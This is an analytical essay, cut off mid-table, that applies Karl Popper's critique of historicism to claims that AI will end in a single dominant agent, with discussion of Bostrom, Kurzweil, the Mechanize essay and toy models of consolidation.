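# The critique of historicism applied to forecasts that AI will end in a single agent

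## What historicism is and what an AI singleton would be

Some people who write about the future of artificial intelligence expect one agent to end up in charge of the world. The agent might be a machine, or a state whose machines have made it impossible to challenge. Marxists made similar forecasts in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when they claimed to know where human society was heading. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) wrote two books arguing that nobody could know such a thing, and he called the doctrine he was attacking historicism. Applying his critique to AI takes some care, because he aimed it at one kind of forecast and writers on AI make several kinds.

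### Historicism in Popper's sense

Historicism, as Popper used the word, is the view that history follows discoverable laws from which one can predict its future course. He defined it as an "approach to the social sciences which assumes that historical prediction is their principal ..." (quoted in Jordan's *Philosophy and Ideology*, 1963). In his definition, historicists hope to achieve this aim by uncovering the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends that underlie the evolution of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the doctrine draws its plausibility from a comparison with astronomy, on which the laws of history should let social scientists predict revolutions just as the laws of nature let astronomers predict eclipses.

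On Popper's account, historicists deny that society has constant laws like those of physics. They hold that a feudal economy has different regularities from an industrial one, and that human activity changes them. But they still want to predict history. If each regularity holds only within its own period, the only laws that could span all of history are laws about how one period turns into the next, so historicists look for those. An endpoint claim goes further and names the last period. In the case of AI, the claim is that history will end in the rule of a single agent, whatever happens on the way.

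The historical note reproduced in *Tarihselciliğin Sefaleti* (Popper, 2017), a Turkish edition of the book, dates its central thesis to the winter of 1919–20, when Popper was seventeen and had just been through a brief Marxist phase. The thesis was that belief in historical destiny is superstition, and that no scientific or other rational method can predict the course of human history. He had the outline by 1935 and read it as a paper in January or February 1936 at a friend's house in Brussels. Karl Hilferding, a former pupil who later fell victim to the Gestapo, made an important contribution to the discussion. Popper then gave a similar paper in the economist Friedrich Hayek's seminar at the London School of Economics.

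After that Popper held the talk back from publication. He wrote in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that the Social Democrats were the only political force on the continent still resisting tyranny, and he did not want to weaken them by publishing anything against Marxism. Hitler's occupation of Austria in March 1938 changed his mind. By then he was teaching in New Zealand, where he began turning the talk into an article. One section outgrew the rest and became a separate, much longer book, *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He called the two works "my war effort". The philosophy journal *Mind* rejected the shorter one, but Hayek, who was acting editor of *Economica*, accepted it.

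Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* came out in *Economica* in three parts, two in 1944 and one in 1945, and Routledge & Kegan Paul published it as a book in 1957 (University of Klagenfurt, *The Writings of Karl Popper*, 2019). The title plays on Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy*. The book is about what forecasts of historical destiny do to people as well as whether they are sound. Its dedication is to the memory of the men and women who fell victim to "the fascist and communist belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny" (quoted in Marcuse, *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, 1959).

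In the 1957 preface, Popper concedes that the original text had shown historicism to be a poor method but had not refuted it. He then sketches a new argument, from the growth of knowledge, which he did regard as a refutation. Anyone who cites "Popper's critique" may therefore mean either his objections to the method or his claimed logical proof, and one could be wrong even if the other is right.

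Historians and philosophers also use "historicism" to mean the practice of understanding ideas and institutions in their historical setting. The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse, reviewing Popper's book, objected that the word already had a settled meaning. Marcuse wrote that it referred to schools of thought that stress the uniqueness and "equivalence" of cultures, which implies considerable pluralism and relativism. This is nearly the opposite of the view Popper criticized, because someone who believes in one law of development is unlikely to think that each culture develops in its own way. From here on, this report uses the word only in Popper's sense.

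Marcuse's more serious complaint was that he often could not tell who had ever held the theory Popper was refuting so effectively. Popper partly concedes the point in his introduction. He says that he deliberately chose an unfamiliar label to avoid quarrels over words, and that he strengthened the position with arguments that, as far as he knew, no historicist had used, so that it would be worth attacking. Some people did hold the theory. Jordan judged that the definition applied perfectly to the Polish Marxist Adam Schaff, who wrote that historical prediction is a component part of the science of history. Marcuse's question is still worth asking about AI. Anyone who wants to refute the claim that AI must end in a single agent should first find who made it and check how strongly they put it.

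### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could at least prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, which for Bostrom include taxation and the allocation of territory.

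A singleton's domain is everything within its reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were close enough to interfere with it. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect each other.

A singleton can be something other than a machine. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Another is an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced, that achieves world domination. A further example has no ruler in the ordinary sense. All sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept the same basic values, and those values and everyone who holds them together make up the agency.

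The other is a self-enforcing moral code. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour one another. If enough agents accept it and can monitor and enforce compliance, the remaining agents may find it in their own interest to join, spreading the code until it is universal. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton only if the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, which a universal habit of politeness would not.

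A singleton "need not be monolithic", Bostrom writes. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. Even a machine singleton might stay almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as basic security. It might deliberately increase the diversity within it if that served its purposes. In Bostrom's account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. They could be good, bad or neutral, but a bad one would leave no outside society to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants.

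For AI, this means that the number of systems or companies tells us very little about whether there is a singleton. A firm that sells nine tenths of the world's AI services is not a singleton if a state can still tax it, break it up or switch off its data centres. The world remains multipolar, meaning that it has several independent agents, none able to control the rest. The world is also multipolar if two machines are far ahead of everyone else but each can block the other. A billion AI systems, each with a different goal, would form a singleton if they all operated under one set of enforceable rules that none could change alone or escape. Consolidation, the process by which many systems, developers or powers become one agent or come under one, can therefore happen even if the number of machines does not fall.

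The definition covers more than rule by one machine, so a singleton of some kind is at least as likely as a machine ruler and may be much likelier. Bostrom judges the claim that a singleton will arise "more likely true than not", but that claim would also be true if the singleton were a world republic or a shared moral code, so his judgment is not an estimate of the odds of a machine ruler.

### Major evolutionary transitions

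The debate also draws on the biological idea of a major evolutionary transition, in which units that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Animals, for example, evolved from single cells that each reproduced separately. A liver or skin cell in an animal can still divide, but its line normally dies with the body. Only eggs and sperm carry genes into the next generation, and the other cells pass on copies of their own genes by keeping the body alive long enough to breed. Natural selection then works largely on whole animals, and cancer occurs when a cell goes back to multiplying for itself. The transition produced a great many animals, which all compete with one another.

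In the analogy with AI, separately trained and run systems correspond to the free-living cells, and one merged agent corresponds to the animal. The systems would come to depend on a larger whole for their upkeep and copying, until none could persist outside it and the whole controlled which of them continued. The argument is that AI systems may merge in this way because living things have done so several times.

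### Four claims of different strength

The claim that AI will end in a singleton can mean several things, and the differences matter. The table names the possible meanings and lists them in order of strength.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | A singleton could form. | A demonstration that something rules it out |
| Conditional | If certain stated conditions hold, a singleton is likely to form. | Cases where the conditions hold and no singleton forms |
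| Probable | A singleton is likely overall, allowing for every way things might go. | Faults in the reasons behind the estimate, or a poor record on similar forecasts |
| Inevitable | A singleton will form whatever anyone does. | One feasible course of history that ends differently |

People slide most easily from the conditional claim to the probable one. Write S for "a singleton forms" and C for the stated conditions, for instance that one developer gains a decisive lead over all the others. The overall probability is then

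P(S) = P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C).

To use invented numbers, if a singleton is 90% likely given a decisive lead and 10% likely without one, and the chance of such a lead is 20%, then the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%. Someone could therefore be very confident, and right, that a decisive lead would probably produce a singleton, and still think that a singleton will probably never form.

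Bostrom makes claims of different strengths in his note on singletons. He makes the cautious, conditional claim that a singleton is a plausible outcome of many scenarios in which one agency gets a decisive technological lead. He also thinks a singleton is more likely than not, partly because of a long trend towards larger units of social organization. He claims only a possibility when he writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". He never calls a singleton inevitable in the note, and he describes the matter as an open question.

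Popper's critique applies to the claim that a singleton is inevitable. He distinguished conditional predictions ("If X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the natural sciences mostly make conditional predictions. In the 1957 preface, Popper writes that his argument does not rule out every social prediction, and that economists, for example, can still test their theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His critique therefore does not apply to the claim that a singleton will arise if certain conditions hold, or to the claim that one is possible, which predicts nothing.

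The claim that AI will probably end in a single agent is hard to assess because it has the form of a prophecy with odds attached. Popper's arguments apply to it when the odds come from a supposed law of history or from extending a trend. It is much less clear whether they also apply to odds that a forecaster has reached in some other way, and much of the disagreement about AI endpoints depends on that question.

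Suppose a government is deciding whether to spend money and political capital on keeping AI development spread among several independent powers. If a singleton is inevitable, that spending is wasted. The government can affect only who controls the singleton and how difficult the transition will be, so it has a strong reason to race for control itself. Politics can then do only what Marx thought it could, which is to lessen the "birth pangs" of what is coming anyway. If a singleton will form only under certain conditions, the government can try to influence those conditions, either by stopping any one developer from gaining a decisive lead or by bringing such a lead about under rules it can accept. If a singleton is merely probable, the government has to weigh the possible harms on both sides. Bostrom notes that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky, and that in some situations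 trying to prevent one could be too. He also allows that "enlightened resistance" might lower the chance of one forming, if people came to think it would do more harm than good.

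## What AI writers have claimed about a fixed endpoint

Many writers on AI call some part of the future inevitable, but far fewer say that rule by a single agent is inevitable. Anyone who ignores this difference will end up refuting a view that hardly anybody holds, as Marcuse complained Popper had done.

### Bostrom's reasons for expecting a singleton

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he sets no date. He offers several reasons, some much more open to Popper's critique than others.

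One of Bostrom's reasons is a historical trend toward larger social units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational organizations, regional alliances and bodies of international governance. He takes this trend from Robert Wright's *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* (1999) and writes that "extrapolation of this trend points to the creation of a singleton". This is the part of the note that most resembles historicism. He does not explain there why whatever joined bands into states should also join states to one another, and a trend can stop when its causes do. The later items on his list are also weaker than the earlier ones, since most alliances, unlike nation states, cannot tax or conscript their members, who are free to leave. So although the units have grown, the largest are not obviously agents in the sense his definition requires.

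The argument from a decisive lead does not depend on a historical trend, and would hold even if political units had been getting smaller. An agency that made a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could use its superiority to stop everyone else from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its security depends. But the argument does require that some agency gain a lead, that the lead be big enough, and that the agency use it.

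He also thinks people might come to want a singleton. Independent powers may be unable to stop arms races, or a race to colonize space that uses up the resources they are competing for. If these problems become more obvious, support for a singleton could grow, and a catastrophe could speed this up. He cites the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both came out of world wars. These examples don't support the hypothesis very well, because neither body could overrule a great power.

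Bostrom lists surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communication and AI as technologies that might help a singleton form. But he says cryptography could hinder a singleton that relies on strong central control.

He does not say how much weight he gives each reason, so a reader cannot tell how far his "more likely true than not" would fall without the historical trend. If most of his confidence comes from the decisive lead, Popper's critique hardly affects it. Either way, his verdict counts as "probable" on the four-step scale.

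### Inevitable technology: Adams, Vinge and Kurzweil

The language of inevitability comes mostly from writers on the technological singularity, a supposed point when progress becomes so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. Unlike the similar-sounding "singleton", the term concerns the speed of change, and any number of agents could live through a singularity.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, based on how fast coal extraction was doubling. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

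In 1983, Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, published the first statement that the singularity was inevitable. He held that its arrival was more certain than the process that would bring it about, which "cannot yet be predicted" and was in any case "not important". This is a very pure endpoint claim, because he claimed to know the outcome without knowing the process. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he described some mechanisms. Progress would keep accelerating, and machines would eventually set off an intelligence explosion by designing better machines. He also argued that people would compete to build superintelligence first, and that the prize was so large they would stop at nothing to get it.

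The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most ambitious case. He started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off, but argued that because each new technology builds on the last, their S-curves add up to one unbroken exponential. He named this the law of accelerating returns. On that curve he placed the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, then life, brains and human technology. He predicted that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s, after which intelligence will spread from Earth and saturate the universe. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California website, Kurzweil presents the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable and coming soon. *Ray Kurzweil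 and the Singularity*, an appendix on the historian Michael Bess's website, compares his account to those of the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and describes all such visions as "inescapably metaphysical".

Kurzweil's forecaster critic Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, thinks the whole curve may be the first half of one big S-curve. Fisher and Severini report Kurzweil's answer, which is that the two of them disagree only about when the levelling-off will come. Past data cannot easily settle this. An S-curve with ceiling L has the form

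S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where m is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and S(t) is almost exactly L·e^(r(t − m)), a pure exponential. Modis has had trouble with ceilings too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92% and still rising, though they add that Modis had offered the figure as notional.

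Kurzweil fits Popper's description of a historicist very well. He offers a final period, an approximate date and a law that covers all of history, but no law of consolidation. Perone (2017), in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, mentions that Kurzweil's 1990 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, predicts a new world government, which might amount to a singleton. But accelerating returns would not by themselves produce a singleton, and a universe saturated with intelligence could contain one mind or trillions. The claims of the "inevitable" grade that Vinge and Kurzweil make are about technology.

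### The Mechanize essay and the replies to it

A bold recent statement of technological inevitability comes from Mechanize, a company that works towards automating all human labour. In its October 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilization to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

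Their evidence is that people keep inventing the same things independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on opposite sides of the Atlantic, independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole civilizations have also developed the same things separately. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, a monarch, tax officials and a standing army, although Spanish and Aztec societies had been apart for over 10,000 years.

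Barnett and colleagues then discuss technologies that people have restricted. Countries were able to turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but they did not give up nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but it would take many decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. AI that replaces workers entirely would offer such advantages, they argue, so somebody will build it.

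None of this is about how many agents will be left at the end. The word "singletons" appears in the essay in a quotation from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who used it for discoveries that only one person ever made. The evidence counts somewhat against the argument from a decisive lead, because if rivals usually reach an invention within months of each other, or on the same day, then leads tend to be short. A short lead could still be decisive if AI improves fast enough, but that needs a separate argument.

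Luke Drago answers the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved and who is damned before they are born. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI models that serve individual users, so each side of this dispute has a product to build.

Drago begins with the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilizations all made. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built paved causeways, one more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that wheelbarrows and handcarts need no animals, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull carts. He adds that Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and that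 nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

These are good counterexamples to the claim that inventions follow soon after they become possible. They are weaker evidence against the claim that every society arrives at them in the end, and a defender can point out that Barnett and colleagues wrote "roughly" and "to a first approximation". Wheels are also common in Mexico City today. Drago answers that these came by diffusion, not invention, and that "in the end" makes the claim unfalsifiable. Even if the claim holds over the very long run, delays of a thousand years would make history's general direction no help in predicting what AI companies will do this century.

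Drago's second example is solar power. For a long time renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors paid for it anyway, production grew, and the price fell until it could compete. A defender can reply that solar power spread once it was cheap, as the stream metaphor would suggest, and that Barnett and colleagues had already named energy as a field with plenty of substitutes. Drago's point still holds, because Barnett and colleagues treat the available substitutes as given, and people deliberately created this one. Whether anyone can create an equally good substitute for full automation is a practical question. Drago thinks AI that assists workers might be one, but admits he cannot guarantee it.

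Drago also argues that the narrower rule is unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues can say that any technology people develop early must have offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology people leave alone must not have. This fairly describes how they treat cloning, although their explanation is plausible on its face, since a clone takes as long to grow up as anyone else. They could answer the objection by listing in advance which technologies give a quick and overwhelming advantage, then waiting to see whether any government stops one, but their essay contains no such list. A list would make their law a testable conditional forecast, which is about as much as their evidence supports.

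Drago's weakest argument is that people who recruit others while claiming the outcome is fixed behave as if they were wrong. He cites Marx, who wrote a pamphlet to bring about a revolution he thought inevitable, Calvin, who preached to people whose fate he thought settled, and the Mechanize essay, which ends with a job advertisement. But Barnett and colleagues say openly that the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation, and people can consistently work to hasten something they believe is bound to happen.

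*Water Above the Ocean* is a reply from a self-described technodeterminist, who agrees that technology shapes societies and cites the difference between rice, which needs shared irrigation, and wheat, which suits family farms. But it objects that things can resist such pressures for a very long time. Much of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers rather than the sea, some of it for over a million years, and the Amish and the Thai monarchy have likewise outlasted the pressures against them. It adds that the route matters even when the endpoint is fixed. Britain was going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, even if a singleton were certain to form, it could be a world republic or a dictatorship.

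### Writers who say that one agent must win

The pseudonymous blogger ninjahawk states most plainly that competition among AIs must end in one agent. In *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, ninjahawk writes that "a single dominant agent is the inevitable long-run attractor" wherever agents can improve themselves recursively. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points. The post reports computer simulations that have not been peer reviewed, and ninjahawk describes its derivations as sketches.

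In the model each agent has a capability S that grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1 − β).

Capability grows slower than exponentially if β is positive, exponentially if β is zero, and to infinity in a finite time if β is negative. The model makes β negative once an agent passes a certain threshold, and gives more capable agents a larger share of resources. In 200 runs with ten agents, the agent that started ahead won every time. Adding random noise changed which agent won, but one agent always ended up dominant. Even when two agents shared no resources, the average gap between them grew to a factor of 1,103.

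That last result shows the flaw in the argument, which is that a huge ratio between two agents' capabilities does not give the leader control. Suppose β = −0.3 throughout and two agents grow without affecting each other, one starting at 1.1 and the other at 1. The solution of the equation is S(t) = (S₀^(−0.3) − 0.3t)^(−1/0.3), so the leader reaches infinity at about t = 3.24 and the follower at about t = 3.33. As the leader approaches infinity, the ratio between them grows without limit. But by then the follower is roughly 147,000 times as capable as it was at the start, and it will reach infinity itself in less than a tenth of a time unit. The leader has done nothing to stop it and has no means of doing so, whereas a singleton in Bostrom's sense must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy.

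When agents share resources, the leader can starve the others, which is closer to control, but ninjahawk's results still depend on the settings. When new competitors arrive at a rate of 0.25 per time unit, the incumbent survives in 88% of runs. At 1 per time unit it survives in 48%, and at 6.31 in none, because there are too many competitors for any one agent to gather the resources it needs to cross the threshold. The simulations support at most a conditional claim, not ninjahawk's claim of inevitability. The main condition, that growth becomes faster than exponential past a threshold, is an assumption of the model.

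Palladium magazine's *god hates singletons* (2023) describes a similar line of thought in words. On this view, power imbalances reinforce themselves, and stronger agents can dominate weaker ones up to the limits of technology and organization, which tend to favour scale. Ultimately, one power dominates the world and beyond, or several agents cooperate so closely that they become one. This too is a claim of inevitability, since the resulting agent is "presumed to be destined" for ever higher levels of development. But Palladium presents it as an assumption that other people make, and the article's title is critical of it. The step from favouring scale to a single power also needs proof, because a tendency towards larger units could stop at two powers.

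Other writers draw on evolution to describe how a single agent could arise. The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly's blog, reports John Stewart's view, from the book *Evolution's Arrow*, that evolution extends cooperation over ever larger spans of space and time. Atoms formed molecules, and molecules formed replicators. The next step, the ninth, would be from human society to a global super-organism of humans and their machines. This argument from major evolutionary transitions is conditional, since the post adds that both humans and the machine would have to benefit. In *The Second Superintelligence*, Tyler says people have theorized that a single organism could fill the whole living world and never reproduce, leaving natural selection nothing to choose between. *One Big Orgainsm*, on the same website, suggests that the dominant organisms could fuse and "perhaps" escape evolutionary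 forces as a result.

Some writers who take singletons seriously leave the outcome open. *Paths to singleton* distinguishes worlds where a singleton is infeasible, where it would take an extraordinary effort, and where it is so easy that it will probably happen without anyone intending it. An agent that can see ahead might make the extraordinary effort, or put as much effort into stopping someone else from creating a singleton. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a singleton alongside an oligopoly of a few competing AIs in a "semi-stable equilibrium" and a world of almost infinitely many AIs.

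Some AI writers do make claims that a critique of historicism applies to, but those who make them about a single agent are fewer and more obscure than the talk of inevitability would suggest. Bostrom's version is the most influential, and he presents the outcome only as a probability.

### What the dispute is about

Fisher, a political theorist at Georgetown University, and Severini, a doctoral student there, asked why experts who understand the same machines disagree so much about what those machines will lead to. They divide the experts into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, say that the change is inevitable. Weak ones, such as Bostrom in 2009, say that it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.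 Weak skeptics, including Modis, are willing to forecast the distant future but prefer a different curve. Strong skeptics, whose view is closest to Popper's, think that nobody can usefully make such forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

In their account, anyone who takes a position on AI's long-term effects has to answer three questions. Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and would we recognize it? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology? And will innovation keep outpacing the obstacles to it? On the last question, they expect stagnation if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, steady growth if the two keep pace, and a singularity if innovations grow faster. They conclude that the disagreement is mostly about history and the nature of technological change, and that its central questions may never be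 fully answerable.

This is right about the inevitability claims but a little too strong about the rest. The race between bottlenecks and innovations is partly measurable, and Fisher and Severini themselves cite a 2020 study which found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years. The first question may also matter less than they think, since a machine could transform an economy without anyone agreeing that it was truly intelligent. Even answering all three questions in Kurzweil's favour would not show whether one agent or many would be left, because that also depends on whether a lead in AI tends to grow or shrink.

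In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turned away from Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini's most useful point for judging probable forecasts is their suspicion that these experts had absorbed the same ideas about exponential progress that Bostrom was trying to avoid. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized, and the more recent survey had a response rate of 31%. If Fisher and Severini are right, a belief in historical destiny can influence a forecast even when the forecast is stated as a probability. They do not show how much it changed the numbers, though, and the surveys asked when human-level AI would arrive, so any bias in them would not carry over directly to Bostrom's earlier judgment about singletons.

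### Earlier uses of Popper against the singularity

A few authors have already brought Popper into this debate, always against the singularity. In a 2017 blog post, Perone compared Kurzweil's exponential laws to the developmental laws that Popper's historicists claimed to have found. He objected to people presenting Kurzweil's predictions as science. He said he did not object to the predictions themselves, and he thought some had come close to the truth. This use of Popper is modest and defensible, and it leaves open whether any given prediction is true.

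The philosopher Mark Silcox applies Popper's own categories to the singularity in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*. Popper contrasted prophecy with "technological prediction", a prediction of what people would have to do to get a certain result. Silcox argues that the singularity falls between the two. It would be an engineering project, but its proponents also say that human reason is too limited to understand what comes after it. Much the same applies to a machine singleton. Engineers can ask what it would take to build one, but the claim that it will then rule forever is a prophecy about a kind of agent that nobody has observed.

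Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related charge of technological determinism against recent scenarios in which humans gradually lose power to AI. He objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would watch their own decline without organizing against it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The objection works against any forecast that leaves out resistance, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. In a race for a decisive lead, most people might not get a say in time.

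The most direct accusation comes from the systems theorist Graeme Donald Snooks in his chapter "Is Singularity a Scientific Concept or the Construct of Metaphysical Historicism?" (2020), published in a volume on the singularity and global history edited by Andrey Korotayev and David LePoire. According to Fisher and Severini, Snooks charges Kurzweil and others with unscientific historicism because their models cannot support the conclusions they draw.

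Snooks does not share Popper's reasons. He thinks Kurzweil needs a better dynamic model, whereas Popper thought no model could predict the course of history. In *Big History or Big Theory?* Snooks tries to uncover "the laws of life" and make useful predictions from them. One of his proposals, which *As Big as it Gets* calls the Snooks–Panov algorithm, is that each great biological or technological transformation took a third as long as the one before. If the first lasted a time D, all the later ones together would last D/3 + D/9 + D/27 and so on, which adds up to D/2. If the pattern continued without limit, infinitely many transformations would occur before a fixed date, and the result would be a singularity after all.

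## Why a trend is not a law

Snooks's series of ever shorter transformations describes the past. Even if it fitted every transformation exactly, that alone would not show that the next one will arrive on time. Popper's argument for this applies to any forecast that extends a historical series, including Bostrom's extrapolation from bands and states to a singleton.

### One history and no second case

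Life on Earth has evolved once, and human society has developed once. Popper accepted that causal laws govern both processes throughout, and in a passage of *The Poverty of Historicism* quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he mentions the laws of mechanics, chemistry, heredity and natural selection. But he denied that a description of the whole process is a further law. "Political units have grown larger since the Stone Age" describes one planet during one period. It is what Popper called a singular statement, of the same logical kind as "the Thames froze in 1814".

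A law covers every case of a certain kind, so one genuine exception refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the conservation of energy, which amounts to the claim that there are no perpetual motion machines. An AI equivalent might be "competing agents that can improve themselves always end up as one agent". Popper did not object to guessing such a law from a single case, and he thought the guess might be right. But he thought scientists should take it seriously only after testing it on new cases, and anyone confined to one history has no new cases. He wrote that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help someone predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

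People can predict what a caterpillar will become because they have watched many others develop. A forecaster who thinks today's AI developers are at an early stage of becoming one agent likewise needs other cases that have already gone through all the stages. The usual candidates are unified states and multicellular animals, and the forecaster has to show that AI developers share the features that made the parts of those states and animals merge.

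Popper also explained where trends come from. He held that we explain an event by deducing it from universal laws and particular facts, which he called initial conditions. Suppose a thread breaks. The laws are that every thread of a given structure snaps above a certain weight, and that for this structure the weight is one pound. The initial conditions are that the thread has this structure and that somebody hung two pounds on it. If they had hung half a pound, it would follow from the same laws that the thread would hold.

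A trend depends on conditions as well as laws, so it can stop when conditions change, even if the laws stay the same. Popper's example was the trend Marx saw towards an accumulation of means of production, such as factories and machines. He did not expect it to last if the population shrank rapidly, which might happen for reasons outside economics, such as a biochemical effect of living in an industrial environment. He thought the "central mistake of historicism" was to believe in "absolute trends", which continue whatever the conditions. He accused John Stuart Mill, among others, of this mistake, and gave as an example the supposed general tendency towards "a better and happier state".

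Popper blamed the mistake of treating a trend as a law on a lack of imagination. To find out what keeps a trend going, people have to keep trying to think of conditions in which it would disappear, and he thought historicists could not imagine any. Bostrom does better, since he names cryptography as something that could hinder a centralized singleton.

### Eclipses and revolutions

Popper began his 1948 address to a philosophy congress in Amsterdam, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences" (reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper 1962), with the historicists' comparison between eclipses and revolutions. According to this comparison, a social scientist in 1780 who knew half as much about society as the Babylonians knew about the sky should have been able to predict the French Revolution.

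Popper replies that most scientific predictions are conditional. A physicist can tell us that a boiler will explode under certain conditions. An economist can tell us that a black market will develop if goods are scarce, the government controls prices and nobody effectively punishes illegal sellers. People can turn a conditional prediction into an unconditional one by adding that the conditions hold:

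If C, then E. C holds. Therefore E.

A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can predict that the patient will develop a certain rash. Someone could also predict the rash because of a dream and be right, but no science would support that prediction.

Popper accepted that society has regularities, as the black market example shows. The Marxist writer Novack could give a different impression in *Understanding History*, where he describes Popper as accepting a kind of necessity in physics but no determinism in society. Popper objected to long-range prophecy. A long-range forecast requires its conditions to hold throughout, and he thought this could happen only in systems that are "well-isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system is one, because immense regions of empty space protect it from outside interference and the planets repeat the same motions. The life cycles of organisms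 nearly qualify, if biologists ignore slow evolutionary changes. Modern society does not, because new discoveries, among other things, keep creating situations unlike any before.

Popper's requirement is too strict. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years. The Sun will do this only once, after changing slowly all its life, so it isn't the stationary, recurrent system that Popper requires. Astronomers can still make the forecast because they understand the physics, have seen other stars at later stages, and know of nothing likely to interfere. A long-range forecast therefore needs a good understanding of the conditions and good grounds for thinking that they will last or change in a known way. Long-range forecasts about AI developers don't meet even this weaker requirement, because a war, a new law, a shortage of chips or an invention in AI itself could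 change the conditions under which developers compete.

Popper accepted that some parts of history repeat themselves. New religions and tyrannies arise in somewhat similar ways, and he thought a student of history could foresee them to a limited extent by comparing them with earlier ones. Mergers have also happened many times, so his argument does not rule out a limited theory of when they occur.

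Popper thought the main task of social scientists was to trace the unintended effects of what people do on purpose. Someone who urgently wants a house does not want to push up prices in the district, but tends to do so just by appearing as a buyer. In the same way, developers could produce a single agent that none of them wanted, because each merger looked sensible to the two parties involved.

### A run of mergers that stops

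Suppose 64 equally strong AI developers compete, and in each round every developer considers merging with one other. The numbers here are invented. Rivalry costs each pair 10% of its joint income, because the two duplicate each other's research and have to guard against each other. Merging would end the rivalry, but keeping the combined organization to a single policy would cost 6%. The two could instead stay separate and end the rivalry by treaty, but checking that each kept its promises would cost 20% at first.

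Two developers merge when the gain from coordination exceeds the cost of control. The gain is what merging would save them compared with the cheapest way of staying apart. If R is the cost of rivalry, V the cost of verifying a treaty and K the cost of control, they merge when

min(R, V) > K.

Now let verification become cheaper by four percentage points each round, and keep everything else the same.

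| Round | Developers at the start | Cost of verification (V) | Gain from merging | Cost of control (K) | Developers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 20% | 10% | 6% | 32 |
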